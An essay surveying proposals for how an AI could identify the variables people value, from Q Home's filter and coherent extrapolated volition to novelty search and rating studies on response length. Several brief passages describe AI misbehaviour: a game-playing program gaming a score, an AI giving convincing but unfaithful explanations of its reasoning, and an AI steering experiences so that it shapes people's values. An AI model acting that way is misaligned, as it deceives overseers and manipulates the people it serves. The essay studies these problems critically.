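In the essay *The Computational Anatomy of Human Values* (2023), the neuroscience and AI researcher Beren Millidge argues that what people call their values are mostly found among the concepts the cortex learns while it builds a model of the world, not in the circuits that provide basic rewards for things like food and warmth. Many of these concepts come from language and culture, and people connect them with rewards later.

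If this is right, a complete map of the brain's reward circuits would give a very short and misleading list of candidates, with nothing that corresponds to honesty or to a grandmother. The account also suggests why language is a productive source of candidates. If people's values are largely made of concepts they learned through words, an AI trained on those words may have learned many of the same concepts.

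To use the account to read one person's values from their brain, researchers would need recordings detailed enough to identify individual concepts and a way to trace how those concepts influence the person's decisions. No current method does this for a concept as abstract as fairness. Millidge's essay combines findings from neuroscience with ideas from machine learning but doesn't test whether an AI could find values this way. An easier test would be to check whether concepts inside a language model predict which variables people care about, and whether they still do so for people whose culture is rare in the training text.

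Sotala and Millidge agree that values attach to learned concepts, and partial preferences need concepts too, since a person can only compare situations they can imagine. So all three approaches would miss a variable that people have no concept of, even if they would care about it once somebody explained it. Before anyone had heard of the ozone layer, nobody could have learned from people's thoughts, feelings or brain recordings that they would want to keep it. An AI's world model may contain variables like that, but it will also contain a vast number that nobody would care about.

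## Filtering all variables by how easily people can grasp or change them

An AI with a detailed model of the world could also start with every variable in the model and discard those that people are unlikely to care about. Q Home (2025), in *A single principle related to many Alignment subproblems?*, suggests that, by default, people care only about variables they could in principle easily optimize or comprehend. Q Home, a pseudonymous LessWrong writer, argues for this claim with examples but reports no experiments.

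The words "in principle" matter because people can control a variable without knowing that it exists. Cave people could easily control how many stone knives they had. If stone knives are made of quantum waves, then cave people could also control the number of knives made of quantum waves, without knowing any physics.

### From easy variables to hard ones

To apply the rule, an AI needs a way to measure how easy a variable is to grasp. Q Home's example is a green ball in someone's field of view. The ball is easier to follow if it:

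- moves continuously, without jumping from place to place
- moves smoothly, without abrupt turns
- moves slowly compared with other things in view
- has few distinct parts.

A designer would turn properties like these into mathematical tests and apply them to every variable in the AI's model, including latent ones. The variables then fall into classes, from V1, the easiest to grasp, to Vn, the hardest. The boundaries between classes are partly arbitrary.

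Actions are variables too, so the AI can sort them in the same way, from A1 to An. To measure how easy a variable is to change, it looks for the simplest action that is correlated with changes in that variable. The variable is easy to change if a push of the hand is enough, and hard to change if it takes a very intricate action.

Q Home calls this definition incomplete, and one gap is that it relies on correlation. Opening an umbrella is a very simple action that is correlated with rain, but closing the umbrella doesn't stop the rain. The AI would also have to check that the action causes the change.

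An earlier post by Q Home, *Half-baked idea*, describes an imaginary game in which everything is made of small balls and the player wants to push boxes to a certain place. As the player moves, their coordinates go into a pseudorandom number generator, and its output makes some of the balls swap places. The player therefore affects individual balls but can't control how. The boxes go where the player pushes them, so the AI should guess that the player cares about boxes.

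Q Home similarly ranks several things related to diamonds by how likely people are to care about them. Images of diamonds and the clouds of atoms that we call diamonds come first. Individual atoms come next because they are too small to handle easily, followed by the photons that bounce off diamonds, which are too fast. Quantum entanglements between a diamond's atoms and other atoms come last.

The ordering doesn't measure importance. Q Home considers hunger easier than anger, and anger easier than love, because simple actions affect hunger and anger more reliably, but few people would conclude that love matters least. Many very easy variables, such as the number of pebbles on a particular driveway, matter to nobody. Even if Q Home is right that people care only about easy variables, an AI would still have to find out which ones.

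### Searching a game's memory

Q Home compares the filter to a trick for cheating at video games. A game stores its variables, such as the player's remaining lives, at numbered places in memory called addresses. A player who wants infinite lives has to find the address that stores the number of lives, and a program called a memory scanner can help. The player loses a life, keeps only the addresses whose values went down, and repeats. They can also gain a life and keep the addresses whose values went up, or keep the same number of lives and discard any addresses whose values changed.

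Suppose there are 10 million addresses, and the player keeps those whose value drops by exactly one whenever a life is lost. If one in 200 irrelevant addresses passes by chance each time, about 50,000 irrelevant addresses remain after one lost life, 250 after two, and about one after three.

Two relevant addresses also remain, one holding the real number of lives and the other the number shown on the screen. More rounds won't separate them, because both drop whenever the player loses a life and the filter uses only the timing of changes. The player can tell them apart by overwriting one with 9. Changing the real count gives the player nine lives, while changing the displayed count only makes the screen show nine, and the game still ends when the real lives run out.

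Even then, the right address depends on what the player wants. Someone faking a screenshot would want the displayed count. This is a version of the pointers problem, and it also arises with diamonds and images of diamonds. Both are near the top of Q Home's ordering, and an AI that chose the images could achieve its goal with a good picture.

*Half-baked idea* tries to solve part of this problem. In its example, an AI sees a room full of animals through a camera and should care about the animals, not the pixels. Q Home suggests that the AI look for the world model with the most objects that move the way the animals in the video do. The world contains many such objects that never appear on camera, so a model that includes real animals would have more of them than a model of the screen alone. The models also need a complexity limit, or the AI could add any number of imaginary animals. If this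 works, the model will contain both the real animals and their images, and somebody still has to tell the AI which to care about. Q Home expects that to be easy once the model is readable.

The comparison with a memory scanner makes the filter look more powerful than it is. The player knows they are looking for lives and can tell when they lose one, but an AI searching for unknown values has no such event to watch for. Each lost life is also a new test, so the list of 10 million addresses shrinks quickly. Testing again whether a variable changes smoothly will usually give the same result.

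The AI could instead use several properties. If one variable in ten passes each of the four tests for the green ball, and the tests are independent, 1,000 of 10 million variables remain. But slow things also tend to be smooth, so the tests aren't independent. If one in ten passes the first test and each of the other three removes half of what remains, 125,000 are left.

*The First Level of Super Mario Bros. is Easy with Lexicographic Orderings* (Murphy, 2013) describes a program that plays Nintendo games by using a simple rule to infer what counts as winning, without being told. Murphy recorded himself playing, then had the program search the console's general memory, which is only 2,048 bytes, for bytes that generally went up. He assumed that a player who is winning makes some number rise. Some of these bytes have to be read together. Going from level 4 of world 1 to level 1 of world 2 is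 progress even though the level number falls, so the program looked for ordered lists of bytes in which earlier bytes take priority over later ones.

This was enough to beat the first level of *Super Mario Bros.* But the bytes that count video frames and track the position in the music also go up, so doing nothing often looked like progress. During development, Murphy's program sometimes reached a point where every plan it was considering was to press no buttons. A frame counter is very easy to follow because it rises by one at regular intervals, but the player's actions don't affect it. The AI would therefore need to test whether people can change a variable as well as whether they can follow it. Q Home's rule joins the two criteria with "or", and the post doesn't settle how to combine them into one ordering.

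Testing for control wouldn't have solved another of the program's problems. In the second level, Mario jumped onto a ledge to collect four coins, because coins raise the score, and got stuck there. The score is easy to follow and raise, but here raising it got in the way of finishing the level.

### Whether people can value what they don't understand

The case for the filter has four steps:

1. If something was too hard for people to grasp or change in the past, it couldn't have become one of their values.
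2. New values grow out of old ones. People come to care about something harder only because it is similar to something easier, as subtle pleasures are similar to simple ones.
3. So a variable that is hard to grasp or change is unlikely to be among people's current values unless it is connected to something simpler, even if they now have the technology to control it.
4. A few fairly simple mathematical properties capture what makes a variable easy, so an AI can use them to sort variables.

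To support the second step, Q Home points out that prehistoric people already had friendship, love and adventure, and that enormous advances in knowledge haven't changed human values very much. This seems broadly right, but the exception in the third step could let in almost any variable. The ozone layer, for example, passes because it is connected to sunburn and cancer, even though nobody can see it and no simple action by one person changes it noticeably. Most variables are connected to something simple if you follow enough causes and effects, and Q Home doesn't define how close the connection must be.

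The commenter Davidmanheim rejected the first step, arguing that people have wanted delicious food for millennia without understanding the chemistry of food or the brain. They picked what they liked, tried other things, and gradually got better at achieving a goal they understood poorly.

Q Home replied that people comprehend a thing if they can follow how it normally behaves, even if they don't know why it behaves that way. A caveman comprehends his spear without knowing any atomic theory. Similarly, a person may care about how food tastes, or about keeping the present link between certain chemicals and tastes, without knowing which chemicals are involved.

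Davidmanheim also objected that people don't comprehend their values at all. On this view, they use the machinery in their brains to evaluate whatever is in front of them and make up explanations afterwards. Q Home answered that this machinery can count as part of a person's ability to comprehend, even if the person can't see how it works.

If people comprehend everything their brains can evaluate, the first step is safer, because it is almost trivially true that they care only about what they comprehend. But this undermines the fourth step, because speed, smoothness and the number of parts don't determine whether a soup tastes good, so they no longer measure comprehension. If comprehension means only what those properties measure, an AI can sort the variables, but good food becomes a serious counterexample to the claim that people care only about what they comprehend.

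Q Home concedes that judgments such as "this song is beautiful" contradict the fourth step, but argues that the problem is limited because people remember their experiences poorly, like very different ones, can't access each other's, and have few ways of controlling them. An AI therefore shouldn't need to know much about the mechanisms behind these experiences to respect people's values. This is plausible if the AI only has to avoid ruining people's food, but less plausible if it has to cook food they enjoy.

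Another commenter, TsviBT, argued that some values depend on not fully understanding the thing valued. Part of the point of friendship is that a friend is another mind that can always surprise you. People who value novelty likewise want something beyond what they already understand.

Q Home replied that people care about the comprehensible properties of things they can't fully comprehend. A player can't follow the changing output of a game's pseudorandom number generator, but can easily want the game to keep the same generator. Similarly, someone can want a friend to stay the same person without being able to predict what the friend will do. TsviBT objected that this describes how people carry out their values over short periods, not the values themselves.

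Q Home's reply seems good enough for finding candidates, because "my friend is still the same person" can go on a list. The AI would still have to know which changes to a friend's mind would make that statement false, and it could learn little about that from speed and smoothness.

### Easy for whom, and with what tools

Q Home also wants to use the ordering to keep an AI from carrying out a task in a strange way. If someone asks the AI to make all cars pink, it is allowed to use paint, because people can easily grasp and change spots of paint. It should not make the cars look pink by arranging individual water droplets in the air, because those are much harder for people to grasp and change.

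The commenter Charlie Steiner pointed out that the AI's measure of simplicity may differ from a person's, so the AI could treat the droplets as the easy option. Technology also changes what is easy. Pink paint is easy to use today only because an industry makes it. An AI starting with no technology might find a way to manipulate people's perception before it could rebuild that industry. If holograms became easy to make, it might switch to those.

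Q Home thinks that people and AIs share many slightly different scales of difficulty, and that any of them would work. The designer would start with properties that are definitely easy for people, then gradually allow harder ones, and should capture everything relevant to human values long before reaching what only top physicists can follow. Q Home also argues that technology can't have greatly changed both what is easy at a basic level and how people pursue their basic values, because otherwise life before it would seem to lack most of what we value.

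The reply about technology is reasonable for friendship and food, but it doesn't work for the hologram. People valued real things long before there were holograms, and a hologram could still be an easy way to imitate them. The reply about shared scales assumes that the AI's measure of difficulty roughly matches ours, which Steiner doubted. An AI could instead learn the scale from people, for example by testing how well they can predict or control different variables, but it would then measure difficulty under today's conditions and with today's tools.

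### Marking off a region

Davidmanheim also argued that you can't learn what lies beyond a few points just by sampling them. People can say whether they like a food they have tasted, and an AI can extrapolate to similar foods. The further the AI goes from anything they have experienced, the more often a simple extrapolation will be wrong.

Q Home accepted the difficulty but denied that the proposal has to solve it. The aim is to "draw a box around human values" and tell the AI not to disturb what is inside, without the AI needing to know exactly which of the contents are values. Q Home has in mind an AI that carries out limited tasks without killing people, seizing power or tampering with people's minds, and says the method isn't meant to learn human values in detail.

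The box would still narrow the search for an AI that has to find the variables people care about. But the driving assistant's box would contain the grandmother, the bakery, the number of left turns and the color of every front door on the route, so the assistant would still have to ask the family or compare their choices to learn which of these matter.

A designer also has to choose the properties that define the box, and a commenter on *Half-baked idea* complained that this leaves designers too much of the work. A short list of properties is easier to write than a list of everything people value, but a mistake in it could be worse because one badly chosen property could remove thousands of variables at once. Using the properties to decide which candidates to examine first, without permanently discarding the rest, would reduce this risk.

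The formal version is unfinished. Q Home still needs a measure of complexity and a way to identify the same object, such as a diamond, in a simple model and a detailed one. Another commenter, Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel, suggested the Kolmogorov structure function, which relates the complexity of a description to how closely it can fit some data. Q Home replied that this function compares whole descriptions, so given a long video of dogs, it might favor a detailed physical model of the scene without identifying which clouds of atoms are the dogs. Natural latents are a more developed attempt at matching variables between models, but Q Home's argument doesn't depend on them, because it needs only the variables that people find easy to grasp or change, not ones that every intelligent system would share.

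The proposal also assumes an AI that forms its concepts in a special language that makes their complexity measurable. TsviBT thought that making such an AI useful was "almost just a restatement of the whole alignment problem". Q Home more or less agreed that this was true of defining the language, but believes the principle explains what the language should be like. Q Home doesn't know how to apply the idea directly to neural networks, so nobody could simply run this filter on a current language model.

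Even a finished filter might become outdated. The commenter TristanTrim said that he would like to improve his own mind, and that a more capable mind could have more exacting preferences, which might lead it to improve itself again. Q Home answered that the principle only has to be true of people's current values. That is enough for an AI whose job is to leave those values alone, but an AI that kept using the same filter would exclude variables that people came to value only after their understanding had grown.

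## Finding new values through reflection and open-ended search

Some things that people will care about aren't yet in anyone's choices, words or thoughts. A forum post, *Objections to Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, contrasts a hunter-gatherer who wants to become chief with a computer scientist who wants to know whether a large random board in Conway's Game of Life could end up with every cell off. The game is a grid of cells that switch on and off by simple rules. The hunter-gatherer lacks the concepts needed to care about this question, just as people couldn't care about the ozone layer before anyone had heard of it.

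Technology can also split a familiar value in two. *The Specification Trap* (Spizzirri, 2026) describes an AI trained to be transparent, which at first means explaining its reasoning clearly. Once the AI can write convincing explanations that don't match how it reached its answers, people need to distinguish clear explanations from faithful ones. Faithfulness is then a new variable, and old ratings of transparency don't show how much people care about it. Spizzirri concludes that any fixed encoding of values will stop fitting the world that AI creates, and that updating it doesn't solve the problem because the world keeps changing. That seems a good reason to keep searching, provided the search can find variables nobody has named.

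### Coherent extrapolated volition

Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, proposes that a very capable AI should act on what humanity would want after much more learning and reflection. He starts with Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A, although the diamond is in box B. Fred's decision is box A, but his "volition" is box B, because he would choose it if he knew. For harder questions, the AI has to imagine a Fred who differs more from the real one:

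- He knows more, and not only about boxes.
- He thinks faster or better. After another week's thought, he might see a much simpler way to get what he is after.
- He is more like the person he wishes he were. Suppose Fred decides to kill Steve and says it is because Steve hurts people. His real reason is hatred, and he wants to be someone who doesn't hate. With less hatred, he would be horrified by the plan, so the AI shouldn't count it as part of his volition.
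- He has grown up further in the company of other people.

The AI would extrapolate everyone's preferences in this way and look for strong agreement. A strong, clear preference held by 10% of people might outweigh a weak, confused one held by 60%, so this differs from a majority vote.

Extrapolation could bring in new variables because it starts from whole minds instead of a list. Yudkowsky imagines a utility function with a component for each human drive, U1 to U245, and a designer who writes down only the first ten. An AI that worked from this list would ignore the rest, but an accurate model of a person's mind would still predict how the person would react when something violated the missing drives. Reflection can also change what people care about. Yudkowsky wants the AI to look far enough ahead to find practices that seem harmless now but would later horrify people, as slavery does today.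 His possible examples include keeping chimpanzees in cages and sending children to school.

The further the AI extrapolates, the harder its conclusions may be to explain to the people they are about. Yudkowsky calls this difficulty "distance", and thinks that as it grows, the case for acting should weaken much faster than the case for not acting. Suppose there is an 80% chance that our distant future selves will value cheesecake enormously, for reasons we can't understand. The AI shouldn't fill our lives with cheesecake, but it should probably stop anyone from destroying the cheesecakes we have. This is a sensible way to treat any candidate value that comes from predicted reflection. But Yudkowsky had second thoughts about building such rules into the first version, because they might make a poor design too hard to replace.

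The proposal sets a goal but gives no algorithm for reaching it. Yudkowsky calls the extrapolation procedure "something complicated" and hopes for a first version just good enough to work out which procedure people would prefer. The proposal also suits widely shared wishes better than personal ones. For example, humanity will never have a coherent wish to drive past one particular grandmother's house, but it might wish for families to be free to visit whom they like.

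### Whether reflection has one endpoint

A person could end up with different values depending on how she reflects. Suppose a novel contains no false claims but turns most of its readers into egoists. An altruist who learns this has to decide whether her ideal self has read the book. Reading it looks like brainwashing to her now, but if she became an egoist by reading it, she would think of the change as an insight.

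Giving her ideal self every relevant fact and every book doesn't settle what she would value, because the order in which she receives them may affect the result. Suppose her values lie on a scale from 0 (pure altruism) to 1 (pure egoism), and each book moves her halfway toward the book's position. She starts at 0.5. If she reads a purely egoist book and then a purely altruist one, she moves to 0.75 and then to 0.375. If she reads them in the opposite order, she moves to 0.25 and then to 0.625, so she ends up closer to egoism than to altruism.

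The AI could let a person choose how to reflect, but she may be conflicted about that too. Some people would also choose to stop early and keep a comforting falsehood. The AI could instead use the method she would choose after ideal reflection, but someone would first have to define ideal reflection. Her approval of a method after going through it isn't enough to justify it, because someone brainwashed into caring only about paperclips would probably approve of the brainwashing.

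In most subjects, we can judge a method of reasoning by whether it gets the right answers. But if extrapolation is what makes an answer about values right, we have no independent answer to check the method against.

Yudkowsky deals with part of this problem. He says the AI should keep people's options open and wait where the future depends on decisions they haven't made. If their wishes are too unpredictable or contradictory to extrapolate, a young AI should call a programmer or shut down safely. These rules cover the case where one extrapolation procedure gives several results, but they don't settle which procedure to use. He wants people's wishes "extrapolated as we wish that extrapolated", which is circular because the AI would have to extrapolate their wishes to learn how to extrapolate them.

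Different ways of reflecting may still agree about a lot. Few would lead anyone to spend their life harming themselves for no reason, and most would probably preserve some concern for friends. An AI could treat a variable that emerges from many ways of reflecting as a stronger candidate than one that emerges only if the person reads a particular novel first.

### Learning your own values from how things feel

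People often say things like "I thought I wanted that job, but now that I have it I don't." In *We Don't Know Our Own Values, but Reward Bridges The Is-Ought Gap* (2024), Wentworth and Lorell take such remarks literally, as reports that the speaker had a false belief about their own values.

Wentworth and Lorell propose that felt reward is the evidence from which people learn their values. They use this idea to solve two puzzles together. The first is what evidence we could have for beliefs about our values. Two people can agree on every fact about the outside world and still want different things, so those facts can't show either of them what to value. The second is what the brain's reward signals are for, since we don't usually think that what we value is simply the signal.

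They illustrate this with escamoles, a Mexican dish of ant larvae:

1. Someone tries the dish, enjoys it and concludes that it is good.
2. They learn that it is made of larvae, feel disgusted and lower their opinion.
3. Somebody tells them that it is very healthy. They already believe that they value health, so their opinion rises without any new feeling.
4. They reflect that they would feel disgust at any insect in their mouth, whatever their values. The disgust is therefore weaker evidence than it seemed, and they partly reverse the change from step 2.

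Statisticians call step 4 "explaining away". For example, suppose the person first thinks there is a 50% chance that eating larvae conflicts with their values. If disgust is four times as likely when there is a conflict, feeling it raises that probability to 80%. But if an inborn aversion causes disgust 95% of the time when there is a conflict and 90% of the time when there isn't, the probability rises only to 51%.

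An AI could use this idea to look for values that aren't on any list, by suggesting unfamiliar experiences and noting which ones people unexpectedly enjoy. If the family takes a wrong turn and loves the coast road, they have evidence of a value that nobody has named yet. They would still have to work out whether they enjoyed the view or the unhurried drive.

A philosopher, de Font-Reaulx (2026), in *Evidentialism about Reward*, defends a similar view using a standard learning rule. When a learner moves from situation s to situation s′ and receives a reward signal r, it changes V(s), its value function's estimate for s, by

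δ = [r + V(s′)] − V(s)

Suppose a mouse hears a sound and then gets cheese, with a reward signal of r = 1. If both value estimates were zero, the prediction error δ is 1, and the mouse learns to expect something good when it hears the sound. In standard reinforcement learning, r is also what the learner is trying to maximize. De Font-Reaulx instead treats the signal as only evidence of a hidden quantity, "basic value", that the mind is trying to maximize. Pressing a button to produce the signal would therefore be deceiving yourself, which may be why many people find the idea unattractive.

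Under some technical assumptions, the learner's estimates converge on basic value if the signals are right on average, but not if they mislead systematically. In de Font-Reaulx's example, basic value depends on healthy eating but the signal responds to sugar. Eating more doughnuts would never correct that error, so an AI can't assume that enough new experiences will reveal what a person values.

### Learning about values or changing them

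We can explain all of these stories without assuming a hidden value. Someone who tries escamoles learns how they taste, which is a fact about the food, and it seems odd to add that the person had liked it all along. Teenagers who later abandon a grand ideal have usually changed as they grew up, rather than discovered what they really valued at fifteen.

Wentworth and Lorell's follow-up, *Values Are Real Like Harry Potter* (2024), accepts that a person's values aren't a physical object. They compare values to a fictional character, whom we know only through books and films but can still be wrong about. On their account, a person has values to the extent that one consistent set of values gives a short, accurate summary of their reward signals. They acknowledge that this is an empirical claim, and that the skeptic is right if people's signals can't be summarized this way.

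This account offers a way to tell whether a person's values have changed or the person has only learned more about them. If one set of values fits the person's earlier feelings and another fits the later ones, the values have changed, as can happen with age or pregnancy. If the new set also fits the earlier feelings, only the person's beliefs about their values have changed. For example, someone who thinks they want power may discover that they hate trampling on others to get it, and realize that they would always have hated it.

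A commenter on *Values Are Real Like Harry Potter* described rats that dislike salt until they are starved of it, and then like it. Their taste for salt may have changed, or they may always have valued having the right amount of salt in their bodies. After one switch, the two descriptions are about equally long. After ten, "wants the right amount" is still a single rule, while the other description has to list ten changes of taste.

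The test is less helpful for something entirely new, because there are no earlier feelings to compare. If someone tries escamoles for the first time and enjoys them, we can say only that the person would probably have enjoyed them a year ago too.

It also requires deciding which feelings to leave out. Wentworth and Lorell treat a drug rush as interference, like a television screen that suddenly turns half blue. But another commenter pointed out that some people say they like the drug. Someone who values the rush and someone whose reward signals the drug has corrupted could have the same feelings, so choosing between these descriptions seems to depend on what the person endorses.

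A further difficulty is that circumstances such as upbringing may create the values that people later discover in themselves. A third commenter imagined a child whose hard-working friends lead them to feel good about doing their duty. With different parents, the same child would have come to feel good about solving puzzles. In either case, the adult could examine their feelings, find a consistent set of values and describe it correctly. An AI that chooses people's experiences would also help create their values. If it kept offering the family seaside trips until they grew attached to them, it might report their love of the sea as a discovery when it had helped create it.

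### Values people make by committing themselves

In *Human in the Loop!*, the philosopher Ruth Chang thinks that some choices have no answer until a person commits to an option. In what she calls a hard choice, two options are "on a par", which means they can be compared, but neither is better and they aren't equally good. Typically each option is better in some ways, as with careers in medicine and architecture.

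Parity is easy to confuse with equality. If two careers were exactly equally good for someone, a slightly higher salary in one would decide the choice, but often it doesn't. A reward function that gives each option a single score can't represent parity, because when two scores are equal, any improvement to one option puts it ahead. The driving assistant would mistake parity for equality whenever a person chose two options equally often.

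Someone who doesn't know which career is better might also ignore a small raise. Chang distinguishes this case from a hard choice by what it would be reasonable to do. She thinks people can reasonably flip a coin when they are uncertain or can't compare the options at all, but in a hard choice the options themselves never justify doing so. Her claim is about good reasons, not behavior, so an AI couldn't identify hard choices just by observing whether people flip coins.

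In Cherwell's interview *Ruth Chang* (2026), Chang explains how people resolve hard choices. A person who commits to philosophy over law gives themselves a new reason to be a philosopher, which comes from their own will and not from anything about the two careers. Wissenschaftskolleg zu Berlin's *Ruth Chang, DPhil* summarizes her more general view that rational agency "centrally involves making things matter".

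If she is right, an AI makes a mistake when it tries to predict the answer to a hard choice from earlier data, however good the data are. She proposes that AI systems recognize hard choices and hand them to people. People would then give input when the existing reasons run out, not only when designers set the goals or somebody approves the result. According to *The Parity Model*, from Oxford's Faculty of Law, she now leads a publicly funded project to develop the approach.

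Recognizing these choices may be difficult. Wang (2025) argues in *AI Agents and Hard Choices* that agents built to optimize several objectives at once are structurally unable to identify options that can't be ranked on a common scale. Such an agent can find the Pareto frontier, but many choices between options on the frontier are easy. For example, two routes can both be on the frontier if one takes a second longer but costs $50 less, and few people would find it hard to choose between them.

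Wang also argues that asking a person isn't enough in many settings where agents make decisions. Similarly, Spizzirri argues that asking every time doesn't scale, while not asking means that the system must use a hidden weighting or break the tie arbitrarily. According to Laitinen and Sahlgren (2023), the machine can't make the commitment itself either, because robots can't create reasons by an act of will. They also doubt that a designer's or user's commitment would be enough for a robot that acts on its own. This matters less if the AI only advises. An AI career adviser can describe the two lives and leave the commitment to the person choosing between them.

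A commitment adds variables to a person's list later rather than immediately, since the person already knew about both careers. After ten years, the philosopher may care a great deal about whether a certain argument about free will works, which they wouldn't have cared about as a lawyer. Their list of values then depends on a choice that could reasonably have gone the other way.

### Searching for novelty

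Computer scientists have developed algorithms that look for new things without aiming at a fixed goal. Lehman and Stanley (2011), in *Abandoning Objectives*, introduced novelty search to a wide audience. It is a form of evolutionary search, in which a program makes random changes to its current solutions and keeps some of the results. Instead of keeping those closest to a goal, novelty search keeps the ones that behave least like anything it has already found. The score is the average distance to the k nearest earlier behaviors:

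novelty(x) = (1/k) · Σ distance(x, neighbor i)

If a robot finishes 2, 3 and 4 meters from the three nearest places where earlier robots finished, its novelty is 3.

In their best-known experiment, Lehman and Stanley evolved controllers for a simulated robot in a maze with dead ends near the exit. A search that rewarded finishing close to the exit solved the maze in 3 of 40 runs, because the robots got stuck in the dead ends. Novelty search, which rewarded only finishing somewhere new, solved it in 39 of 40.

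This is an impressive result for a search that ignores the exit, and it suggests why aiming only at known values could keep an AI from finding others. But the researchers had decided that "new" meant a new final position, so a robot that took an original path to a familiar place got no credit. The designer still had to choose variables, in this case the ways in which two things can differ.

Quality-diversity search looks for solutions that are both good and different from one another. In MAP-Elites, which Mouret and Clune presented in *Illuminating Search Spaces by Mapping Elites* (2015), the designer divides the possible behaviors into a grid. The program repeatedly changes an existing solution, works out which cell the new one belongs in, and keeps it if that cell is empty or holds a worse one. A travel assistant planning a family's day out could use one axis for the length of the day and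 the other for how much of it is outdoors, and keep the cheapest trip in each cell. The family would see long indoor days and short outdoor ones, even if neither is cheapest overall. Noise isn't on either axis, so they would see both quiet and busy days only by luck.

Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Quality Diversity through Human Feedback*, learn the axes from people. A person looks at item A and says whether B or C is more like it. If the answer is B, the program adjusts its measure of distance, d, to reduce

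loss = max(0, m + d(A, B) − d(A, C))

where m is a small margin. With m = 0.1, d(A, B) = 0.5 and d(A, C) = 0.4, the loss is 0.2, so training brings A and B closer together or moves A and C apart. The program then searches for variety along the dimensions it has learned. Nobody has to name these dimensions, so the method could pick up a difference that people see but have no word for.

*OMNI* (Zhang, Lehman and colleagues, 2023) uses a language model to judge which tasks are interesting for an agent in a simulated world. Without this, the agent could practice endless trivial variations, such as collecting two pieces of wood and then three. The language model is given the tasks the agent can already do and predicts which others people would find worthwhile and new. The agent then concentrates on those where it is also making progress. In a successor, *OMNI-EPIC* (Faldor, Zhang and colleagues,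 2025), the language model also writes the code for new environments and tasks, so the search is no longer limited to a prepared set.

All of these methods find variation that people notice or find interesting, which is not the same as variation they value. People can tell a red front door from a blue one without caring which they pass. They may also care about differences they can't see, such as whether the grandmother is happy or only acting cheerful. A language model's judgments about what is interesting come from its training, so they will probably miss what only one family finds interesting.

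The methods would be more useful for generating experiences for people to react to. An AI could generate a varied set of days out, let the family try a few, and treat their enjoyment as evidence. The maze robots could try many thousands of behaviors, but a family has perhaps fifty free Saturdays a year, so most of the search would have to use descriptions or simulations. People may not be able to tell from a description how they would feel about something.

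### Whether there is a right answer

If people discover their values, a search for new ones has a right answer, and the order of the search shouldn't change it. Suppose someone starts with even odds on whether they value solitude. A pleasant week alone is three times as likely if they do, and an unhappy weekend alone is twice as likely if they don't. The odds end at 3 to 2 in favor whichever experience they consider first, because multiplying 3 by ½ gives the same result in either order. The order can affect how long the search takes, but if two careful searches of the same person disagree, at least one contains a mistake or needs more evidence.

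If people partly create their values, the altruist with her two books is a better model. Searches that start differently can end differently without any error, and no prior fact about the person makes one result correct. Whoever chooses the order of experiences therefore has some control over the result, even if none of the experiences is deceptive and the person makes every choice freely. An AI that picked the order to make the search faster would be influencing what people come to value, without anyone having decided that it should.

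Real experiences can also affect one another. The weekend alone may have been unhappy only because it came straight after a week alone. The order would then change the evidence the person received about solitude, even if its value to them were fixed.

Researchers could give similar people the same experiences in random orders and compare what they end up caring about. Large, lasting differences would suggest that the experiences created values rather than revealed them, or that feelings misled some people more than others. Agreement would be reassuring but not conclusive, since a month in a pleasure machine might leave everyone preferring it, whatever they did first.

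Hunger, pain and the company of friends seem likely to matter to people whatever order they encounter things in, while how much they care about a career or a religion may depend heavily on what they encountered first. Until an AI can tell which kind of variable it is dealing with, it should avoid actions that prevent people's values from developing in other ways. For example, selling a family's house and moving them to the mountains would make it harder for them to find out whether they would love living by the sea.

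## Deciding which candidates matter, where to look and when to stop

Most sources of candidates produce far more variables than people care about. An AI needs a way to decide which ones matter, some idea of where to look for those it has missed, and a rule for when to stop.

### Three tests for a candidate

- Prediction: does the variable help to predict people's choices in data that the AI didn't use to find it?
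- Intervention: if the variable changes and everything else stays the same, do people choose differently?
- Endorsement: do people agree, on reflection, that the variable should count?

The driving assistant's candidates might do as follows.

| Variable | Predicts choices | Changing it alone changes choices | The family endorses it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passing the grandmother's house | Yes | Yes | Yes |
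| Passing a bakery on the same road, where they never stop | Yes | No | No |
| Passing a burger restaurant, where the children make a fuss | Yes | Yes | No |
| The happiness of a stranger abroad | No | No | Yes |

Prediction is the easiest test to run because it uses existing records, but it can't distinguish the bakery from the grandmother. Intervention rules out the bakery but keeps the burgers. An AI that required a candidate to pass all three tests would drop the stranger, whom the family can't affect. Endorsement should therefore decide what the AI aims for. The other two tests help it choose what to ask about and give some protection against people approving of whatever sounds good.

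### Response length in chatbot ratings

The tests give conflicting results for the length of a chatbot's answers. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, analyzed 29,347 responses that 1,396 PRISM participants had rated from 1 to 100. They compared responses to the same prompt, controlling for which model wrote each one and where it appeared on the screen. Of the twelve features they measured, length had the strongest link to ratings. An increase of one standard deviation in length was associated with a rating 5.56 points higher, compared with 3.69 points for the same increase in relevance to the prompt.

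The link is weaker elsewhere. It fell to 1.84 points when PRISM participants later compared two responses from the same model. In the data that *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) describes, chosen responses average 956 characters and rejected ones 940. *Cheems* (2025), a guide to building Chinese reward models, reports that people tend to favor the longer response when the gap is moderate and the shorter one when the gap is very large. Length therefore often passes the prediction test, but sometimes only narrowly.

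*JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the intervention test. Practicing attorneys compared legal work that a language model had written at three levels of quality. The better piece was also the longer one in 99.3% of pairs, so their choices couldn't show whether they preferred quality or length. The researchers then replaced the weaker piece with a new version longer than the "excellent" one, and twelve of the attorneys judged 300 of their pairs again. They had chosen the excellent piece 70.3% of the time before, and now chose it 43.7% of the time.

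Yang and colleagues use a simple model to estimate how much of the preference goes with length. If L is the part that goes with length and Q is the rest, then

before = 50% + Q + L, and after = 50% + Q − L

This gives L = 13.3 percentage points and Q = 7.0, so about two-thirds of the excellent work's original advantage is associated with length. The estimate is rough (95% interval about 44% to 94%), and the new versions may also have contained more useful analysis.

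A cleaner test would change one thing and hold the rest fixed. For example, *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) instructs a language model to rewrite a vague answer more precisely at roughly the same length. Length is harder to isolate, because extra words either add content or are padding.

The evidence on endorsement is mixed. PRISM's survey had no question about length, but participants could mention it in written comments. Chen and colleagues detected at least one request for shorter answers from 7% of participants and at least one for longer answers from 24%. The true shares are probably higher, since their detection rules seem to catch only about a fifth of such requests. People who asked for shorter answers gave length less weight in their ratings. But by the study's estimates, someone who asked for shorter answers in one conversation out of five would still rate an answer about 4 points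 higher for each extra standard deviation of length.

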